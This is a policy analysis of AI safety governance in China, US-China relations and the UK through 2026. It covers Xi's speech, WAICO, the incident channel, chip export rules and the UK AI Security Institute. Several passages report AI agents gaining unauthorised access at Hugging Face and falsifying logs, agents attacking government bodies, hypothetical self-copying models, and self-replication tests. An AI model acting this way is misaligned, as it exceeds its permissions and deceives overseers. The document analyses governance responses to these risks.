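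Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worries about systems with the wrong goals. A day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal published an essay that treats human control as the preservation of human judgement and power in an age of AI, a wider and more philosophical concern than a model that evades its developers.

Xi did not define his terms or give a threshold or example. His call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely resembles the official summary of a Politburo session on AI in April 2025. Repeating this language fifteen months later may mean that the government is steadily committed to these measures, or that it still has most of the work to do.

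After this warning, Xi said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not put one country's security above that of others. This was an attack on American export controls, which China has an interest in opposing because they reduce what Chinese companies can gain from AI. The complaint does not show that the warning was insincere, since a person can believe both that AI is dangerous and that chip bans are a poor response. But Xi asked other governments to give up a tool of competition and offered no limit on China's own models in return.

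The Chinese government's record on this point is also mixed. The Five-Year Plan treats dependence on foreign chips as a security problem. Arcesati also cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models, perhaps out of concern about dangerous behaviour and perhaps to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

### A public good or a market?

Just before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The signatories included Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). Xi called it a major move "to answer the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries.

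He also pledged that over five years China would provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes, set up centres for AI applications with six regional groups such as the African Union, and let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. These would help people, and flood warnings can save many lives, but none of the offers involves testing a frontier model.

Chinese scholars defend this emphasis on principle. Yao et al. (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that an "intelligence divide" could leave poor countries as suppliers of data and buyers of other countries' products. They say China is turning AI from a competitive resource of a few countries into a tool for development, and that cooperation should not create "new forms of technological dependency". They also point out, fairly, that Western governments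 now put less emphasis on safety abroad.

Yao et al. call AI itself an international public good. As economists use the term, it fits AI safety better than it fits training courses, where a place given to one person is not available to another. Open models come closer to the definition because anyone can download them. But Framework 2.0 warns that they will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its only remedy is to strengthen assessment, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Xi nonetheless put open source in his first recommendation, and during the conference the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as the largest open model in the world.

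Other observers see China's AI diplomacy as a sales campaign. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of Chinese open models offers a rare chance "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", from chips to applications. She regards WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto that stack. George Chen of the Asia Group, another consultancy, called WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

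Malaysia, which Yao et al. cite as an example of a country building its own "sovereign" AI, fits both accounts. A Malaysian company runs the infrastructure on Chinese chips with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the national platform has adapted models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Malaysia probably has more control over this system than it would over an American service that it can only rent. China has also gained a customer for both its chips and its models.

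China's choice of institution complicates the argument that it only wants cooperation. China calls the UN the main channel, and the BRICS group, which includes China, rejected duplication in global AI governance in a declaration that Yao et al. cite. A year later, China founded a new organisation in its largest city. The defence is that the UN moves slowly and that a body for practical help need not compete with it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke at the opening. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that he and the visiting leaders praised China's contribution, though that is the host's account.

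Johanna Costigan, another contributor, doubted that China would put promises of equality above its political preferences. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages, and she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, even though it often calls for respect for other cultures. She also thought that American officials who dismiss Xi's offers misjudge the audience for them, because most countries have no frontier laboratory and fear being excluded more than being dominated by China. Schaefer found the offer more attractive than China's earlier, largely unsuccessful attempts at such organisations, but wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed in it.

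Both readings can be true, because China can sincerely want poorer countries to have AI and also want them to buy it from Chinese suppliers, just as the White House hoped to export American technology to its allies. Neither motive requires concern about catastrophe, so WAICO's popularity will be weak evidence of how seriously China takes that danger.

China has selfish reasons to take the common danger seriously. By the earlier inequality, its large population should make even a purely self-interested Chinese government cautious sooner than the American one. The Party has a further reason because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Lu adds that a country that wants to lead must address dangers that worry others, especially as its models approach the frontier.

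If Beijing stopped a Chinese company from releasing a powerful open model because tests showed that the model could help make a pathogen, Beijing would lose sales and influence in the countries it is courting. That would be better evidence than any speech that it sees advanced AI as a common danger. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. But, as with the reported limits on foreign access, it would be hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to keep valuable technology at home.

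### An association without testers

China also has a body that it presents abroad as its AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

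Researchers have found that the association is a coalition of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, whose main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. It gives foreign institutes a clear point of contact outside the UN and gives a platform to people who openly fear catastrophe. One is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity had found a way to create "a new species" and would be eliminated if it did nothing. In the launch text, the association's members called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. The foreign ministry's diplomatic texts do not go nearly that far.

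The table compares the Chinese texts that deal with the governance or safety of AI.

| Date | Text | Main audience | Severe harms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign governments | Misuse by terrorists and criminals; AI outside human control |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launch text | Foreign safety specialists | Misuse by terrorists; catastrophic or existential risks |
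| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Foreign governments, especially in developing countries | None by name |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Chinese regulators and developers | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; loss of control |
| July 2026 | Xi's Shanghai speech | Foreign and domestic | Malicious use; loss of control |

Chinese and foreign specialists get the plainest warnings. Even the association's name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

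The association cannot do what the British and American institutes do. Singer and colleagues saw no sign that it would test frontier models itself, and in mid-2025 it had no visible staff, research teams or budget. The British institute started with 50 million pounds a year and now employs more than 100 people. Some of the association's members do run tests, such as whether a model will help a user make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which makes joint testing with the United States even harder.

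Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine and that the government backs them chiefly to have a place in global discussions. Industry has gone a little further. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments modelled on those made at Seoul. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If so, responsibility would move from people who warn about extinction to a body whose members joined mainly for access to AI.

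Framework 2.0 recommends that companies regularly test for loss of control and have a means of shutting a system down, so a careful Chinese company might well notice if its newest model copied itself to another machine. But neither the framework nor the association can require a company to test or to delay a model's release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require an evaluation for politically sensitive output.

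## What have the United States and China agreed about shared risk while competing?

The United States and China have agreed on a few modest measures against shared AI risk, none of them in a treaty. By late November 2026 they had opened a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised each other a channel for reporting incidents. According to the US, they had also agreed that people should take part in military decisions. That month the US government also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American chips abroad.

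### Talks lapse and resume

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi reportedly agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a selfish government has reason to accept that rule, because a country whose machine started a nuclear war would bear a very large share of the loss.

The two governments held no AI dialogue in the first twenty months after Trump returned to office in January 2025, but they did negotiate about trade. In a deal reached in South Korea in autumn 2025, China agreed to lift its controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

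AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to launch talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Asia Times (2026) reported in July, however, that Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

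The first session of the AI dialogue took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore has senior officials who already meet often, but it is also tied to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither man runs a body that tests AI models.

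### One dialogue with two names

Xi then made a state visit to the United States, and each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. Under that point, the two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

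The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It sets the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese version has "in" November. In these passages, neither government defined an incident, named the officials who would run the channel or gave a date for opening it.

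Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", the Indian newspaper Mint reported, but it kept using its own term. When Bessent spoke in November of a dialogue on superintelligence, the Chinese state news agency's report, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), described the topic as "artificial intelligence".

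For now this is mostly a matter of pride, since the two American terms have the same legal meaning. It could become a practical problem if Washington narrows "super intelligence" to frontier systems, as the review under Executive Order 14434 might propose. If a small, cheap Chinese model then disrupted an American port, Chinese officials could consider it an AI incident while American officials were unsure whether it counted as an SI incident.

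Bessent said future sessions might cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. The first topic is harder to discuss because the agent would probably come from a laboratory in one of the two countries. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports both topics and a Chinese spokesman's reminder that Beijing wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to govern it a few days earlier.

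### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Either country could use the new channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

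Sharing test methods would go further than anything in the September texts. If both governments measured the same danger in the same way, they would be less likely to disagree about p, the probability of a catastrophe, just because one had tested more thoroughly. But a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and its results would show a rival what a country's models can do. The cautious phrase "best practices" would let both sides share general advice while keeping the tests secret.

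Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, also gives a third version of the agreement, in which no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

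These versions differ in what they would allow. If a commander approves the launch of a thousand drones that then choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the third version, because a human was involved in launching it. It breaks the first, because the drones make hundreds of military decisions with nobody involved. But even the first version would allow an officer to approve two hundred targets in a minute, which involves a human in each decision without giving them control over it. The reported nuclear agreement of 2024 was narrower but clearer, because it concerned human control over one kind of decision.

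The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. According to Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, Xi called on the two countries to "guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used much the same words in Shanghai in July. Bessent may have been describing a private understanding, or he may have read a specific promise into a general remark. His claim would be more credible if both sides had published it, and it fits poorly with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

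It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as planned. The Korea Times took the September promise of a "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the presidents kept the promise, in an hour-long meeting that also covered trade and Taiwan. But the Chinese commerce ministry had described a dialogue led by He and Bessent, which sounds like a separate session, and neither Global Times nor the Reuters report mentions one. By contrast, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, gives an exact date for the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, 13 November.

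### The chip rule of 16 November

Six days after Bessent's speech, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, released a rule against Chinese companies renting time on the most advanced American chips in other countries. The companies could not lawfully buy these chips, but it had appeared that they could rent them, and renting had kept them supplied with American computing power. BIS had advised that a company providing computing as a service was not exporting anything, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

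BIS had already discouraged the practice. When it announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Framework, it kept the older controls on China and warned suppliers that providing computing to train models for Chinese companies was a possible sign of weapons or military-intelligence work (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). BIS said in another notice that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export law.

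The 2026 rule replaces the warning with a licence requirement. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with its headquarters or parent in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by spreading one job across several sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

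Twelve million units is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 750 can do about 7.5 × 10^17. At full speed, they would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for training runs in Biden's 2023 order. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing for ordinary business but far too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

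BIS also required licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, exempting American companies that meet reporting requirements, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Framework. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few while China built its own chips.

BIS said the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury thus directed the toughest new restriction on China's AI industry while its secretary, Bessent, led the talks on shared dangers. WilmerHale took BIS's unusual wording as a sign that American agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the rule's formal issue to 19 November, the day the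 presidents met.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, Global Times reported. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told the paper that the United States needed to take "concrete steps" to undo the harm. Xi nevertheless greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng says Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Either both governments have decided to keep their risk talks separate from the dispute over chips, or the talks are so modest that cancelling them would not have hurt Washington much.

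The rule gives China no reason to be careful. Its limit depends on who owns a company and how much computing it rents, so a Chinese laboratory that tests its models thoroughly faces the same limit as a reckless one. Defenders of the rule could argue, as Biden's 2024 memorandum did, that an American lead leaves room for caution.

### What the channel would need

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US government broadcaster VOA that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first need to require their main AI companies by law to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, he said, and would probably need technical staff for the job, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulators.

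Neither country clearly meets the first condition, and a government that learns about an incident only from the press will have little to share. The American requirement to report test results ended in January 2025, and the White House Accord does not require companies to tell the government about a dangerous fault. China's safety framework is voluntary, although Beijing can probably get information from a company without a specific rule.

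The specialists described different thresholds. Triolo thought the likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The table applies their descriptions to four invented cases.

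| Invented incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's serious harm | Sisson's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent under test breaks into an American company and does little damage | Yes | No | Accident |
| A Chinese agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital | Yes | Yes | Accident |
| A model copies itself between servers inside its own laboratory | No | No | Unexpected behaviour |
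| Terrorists use a model to plan an epidemic, and police stop them in time | No | No | Deliberate attack, if plots count |

The last two incidents did no harm, but they would tell a rival government the most about catastrophic risk. They are also the ones a government has least reason to report. Let d be the cost of admitting an incident, through embarrassment or lost secrets. Let q be the probability that the other side notices the incident and mistakes it for an attack, and L the loss if it retaliates. A government that considers only its own interests reports when

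d < q × L.

If admitting an incident would cost a government 2 billion dollars and retaliation would cost it 100 billion, reporting is worthwhile when the chance that silence leads to retaliation exceeds 2 percent. That chance is well above 2 percent for an incident that suddenly knocks a foreign hospital offline. It is close to zero for a model that copies itself inside its own laboratory, so silence would cost less at any plausible level of retaliation. Reciprocity could change this, because a government might disclose one of its own near misses to learn about one of its rival's. Such exchanges would fit the dialogue better than an emergency line.

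Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The two militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Officials would need to decide in advance which line to use when a military AI system causes an accident, because choosing one during the crisis could delay an urgent response.

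Technical staff would also have to check whether a government's explanation was true. A government whose hackers were caught inside a foreign power grid could blame a runaway agent. The other side could not tell an honest warning from a false one unless its experts could inspect logs or the agent itself. VOA notes that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even an honest company might therefore pass on a wrong account. Yet the more evidence a government shares, the more it reveals about its best models. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

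### Managing accidents or reducing the danger

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side still has much to gain from moving fast. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

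So far the agreements mainly reduce the chance that an accident leads to a war. This is worthwhile, and a government can value it while still training models as fast as it can, because the channel covers reporting incidents but not avoiding them. Neither side has offered to delay a model, and after the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the earlier inequality, each state keeps all of G, its gain from going ahead.

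The best argument that the talks could do more is that they could show each government that the other is worried. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a government can have more reason to hold back once it believes its rival is worried. Officials who compare test results in private may find that they fear the same things. But each government would still need a way to check that the other was holding back. A channel for incidents cannot provide one, because a rival can race ahead for years without having an incident to report.

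The military agreement may be the exception, because both countries could be accepting a disadvantage. Armed forces that keep people involved in their decisions may be slower than those that do not. Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

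Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each could do within its own system to reduce them. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected the unresolved issues there to be tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

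## How has the balance in United Kingdom strategy changed since it hosted the first summit?

Growth dominated the British government's plans in 2025, but catastrophic risk returned to the top of the agenda in the autumn of 2026. Britain's only leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, but the country also has one of the world's top state institutes for testing other developers' models. Three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have kept that institute going without giving it legal powers.

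### Two aims before Bletchley

Sunak's Conservative government set out its approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no AI law or AI regulator. Instead, existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, would apply five principles in their own fields, including safety, fairness and accountability. The stated reasons were flexibility, agility and encouraging innovation, according to a legal commentary, Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Its writers had asked at the time whether some problems would be covered by no regulator.

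Frontier models were an obvious candidate because they didn't fit any regulator's field. A medicines regulator can check a diagnostic tool, but no regulator covers a model that drafts contracts and can also explain how to grow a pathogen. Ministers did mention an existential threat from artificial general intelligence as one of the unlikely but grave risks that central government should monitor.

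By October 2023 the government was describing such dangers at length in *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The paper covered misuse in weapons and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control, whether through people gradually handing decisions to AI or through AI systems actively reducing human control. Officials noted that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

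The ministerial statement after the summit, published by UK Parliament, linked the two aims: "if we are to seize the benefits of AI, we must tackle the risks". It also announced new funding for AI in medicine and for skills.

The summit's most lasting British product was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce. Ministers asked it to test advanced models and do research on AI safety. Its remit ranged from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", including loss of control. Companies at the summit promised to let it test their models before release. The government said the institute was not a regulator. It could improve estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, but it could not stop a company from going ahead.

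Sunak's ministers accepted in their February 2024 response to the white paper consultation that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better.

### A maker of AI

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised to move faster, pledging binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, included no AI bill, only a softer promise to "seek to establish" suitable legislation.

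The new government's first major AI document, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, was about growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote it at ministers' request, and Starmer took up its 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He proposed expanding public computing power for researchers at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity sooner. A new state unit, UK Sovereign AI, would work with private companies to give the country a stake in frontier AI.

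Clifford gave safety a smaller place, though he recommended expanding the institute's research. He advised ministers to keep the light approach to regulation, which he considered a strength compared with stricter jurisdictions. He also thought national champions would give Britain some influence over the values, safety and governance of AI. Biden's officials had made a similar case for an American lead, but it is harder to make for Britain. A country with a few strong suppliers gains influence over safety only if it is prepared to attach conditions to what they sell, and a government seeking growth will be reluctant to do that.

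### The institute changes its name

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

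Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, but that can't have been wholly true, since bias had been part of its 2023 remit. All his examples involved people misusing AI, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the institute was also dropping loss of control as a concern, as Washington was.

The AI Security Institute still researches catastrophic risk. In April 2025 its scientists published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. The tests cover four parts of the task: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running. The scientists concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million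 research fund, with foreign and private partners.

The renaming removed everyday harms from the institute's remit but kept the extreme ones. This was no great loss to people concerned mainly with catastrophe, and it may even have focused the institute's work. But it left people harmed by biased systems without an expert body on their side, a gap Parliament would return to.

### The bill that did not arrive

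The promised law fared worse than the institute. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026, more than two years after the manifesto, listed no frontier AI bill.

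A week later, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers called for an AI bill and a new regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said that the government's approach had been "to focus on the growth benefits", though it had taken "important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security". Most of the committee's evidence concerned discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress, the kinds of harm that the institute had stopped studying. The committee thought responsibility should sit with the companies that build AI systems, which can currently pass liability on to the firms that use them.

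British regulators have no power to test an AI system before its release or to block one that is too dangerous, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of its report. AISI has no statutory power either, and developers work with it voluntarily. The committee's proposed prohibitions include the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, with public consultation on the details, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That proposal goes much further than the 2024 manifesto.

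The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be right about privacy, which already has a regulator with legal powers, but no such regulator exists for models that evade their developers' control.

The government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A backbench Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill had also reached Parliament, but such bills rarely become law without ministers' support.

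Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has not brought forward a bill of his own, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He defended this at Labour's autumn conference by claiming that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

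John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law lets it train on material that it owns or has licensed. The larger problem is that copyright law does not control how dangerous a model is. A company could license every book it used and still produce a model that helps terrorists, and a model trained abroad can harm people in Britain without anyone having broken British copyright law. Narayan's claim is also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, because if nobody can build a frontier model in Britain, the country is still a taker of the most powerful AI rather than a maker.

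### Burnham takes up loss of control

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. That month the science department, which had been responsible for AI, was broken up and its AI work was spread across four departments. *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions* (Wilson, 2026) predicted that he would regret the change. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), AI was at first a peripheral subject for him and later became a personal priority. Between the two, the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in and of attempts by AI agents to attack government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

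On 12 October Narayan announced measures described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Many of them protect Britain in particular. Officials had already used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, and Narayan wanted the country to become one of the hardest in the world to attack with AI. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Governments have seldom asked companies so plainly to give up the gains from a release, but nothing in the announcement obliges them to comply.

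The government would also explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, against loss of control of AI. The bill toughens the rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires all of these to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent escaped from its developer and shut down a hospital's records, the hospital would have to report the attack. It is unclear whether the laboratory that built the agent would have to report anything, even if its staff had seen the agent try to escape a month earlier. Officials said they would look at how to identify and report near misses, which might close that gap if laboratories were required to report them.

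The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that the measures contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). By contrast, a policy director at the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

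The strongest official warning came at the end of November, when AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes both phrases.

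Their reasoning, as summarised by the business site Inc. Russia, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a stronger successor. AI already does much of the research at the leading companies, although Anthropic had not recorded any fully automated development of a new model. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Mistakes that those systems miss can carry over into the next generation of models, so control could weaken well before research is fully automated.

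The directors also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and much of their data came from the developers' own estimates. They added that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. This weakens the arrangement made at Bletchley, because testing before release comes too late if the danger arises during internal use.

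Burnham put the letter before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, and he said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four principles:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents;
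- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second goes beyond the White House Accord. The G20 also includes China, so Burnham was addressing his request to both leading powers, as Sunak had in 2023. He offered other countries AISI's expertise, and the institute was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. Inc. Russia describes its planned industry standards as voluntary. At home Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, but no frontier AI bill. His office described one new amendment to the cyber bill, which would commit ministers to review whether the bill should cover government services.

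### Did Britain trade safety for growth?

The evidence that the balance has changed comes mostly from 2025. Within five weeks, Starmer's government adopted a growth plan, refused to sign the Paris summit declaration and took "safety" out of the institute's name. The Guardian also linked the delay to the AI bill to Trump. Burnham has stayed close to Washington as well. In *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*, Koopman (2026) reports that he was preparing to announce a defence AI deal with the United States as he went to meet Trump in New York in September.

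But Britain had little binding safety law to give up. Sunak's government never imposed a duty on frontier developers, so Labour gave up only its own promise. The Paris statement contained almost nothing about catastrophic risk. By November 2026, Burnham was asking for international guardrails that Trump had publicly dismissed, a contrast drawn in the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV.

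The other reading, that Britain kept a strong testing body and left rule-making to others, fits the record better. AISI survived a change of party and two changes of prime minister, its work on loss of control grew, and its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. The weakness of this arrangement is that AISI needs permission from others to test frontier models. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from access to these models, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and AISI had only recently resumed its tests when Narayan spoke in October. The Cabinet Office said the tests resumed after work with developers and the US government. British safety work therefore depends partly on good relations with Washington, and a minister who avoids annoying Trump may be protecting the institute as much as British trade.

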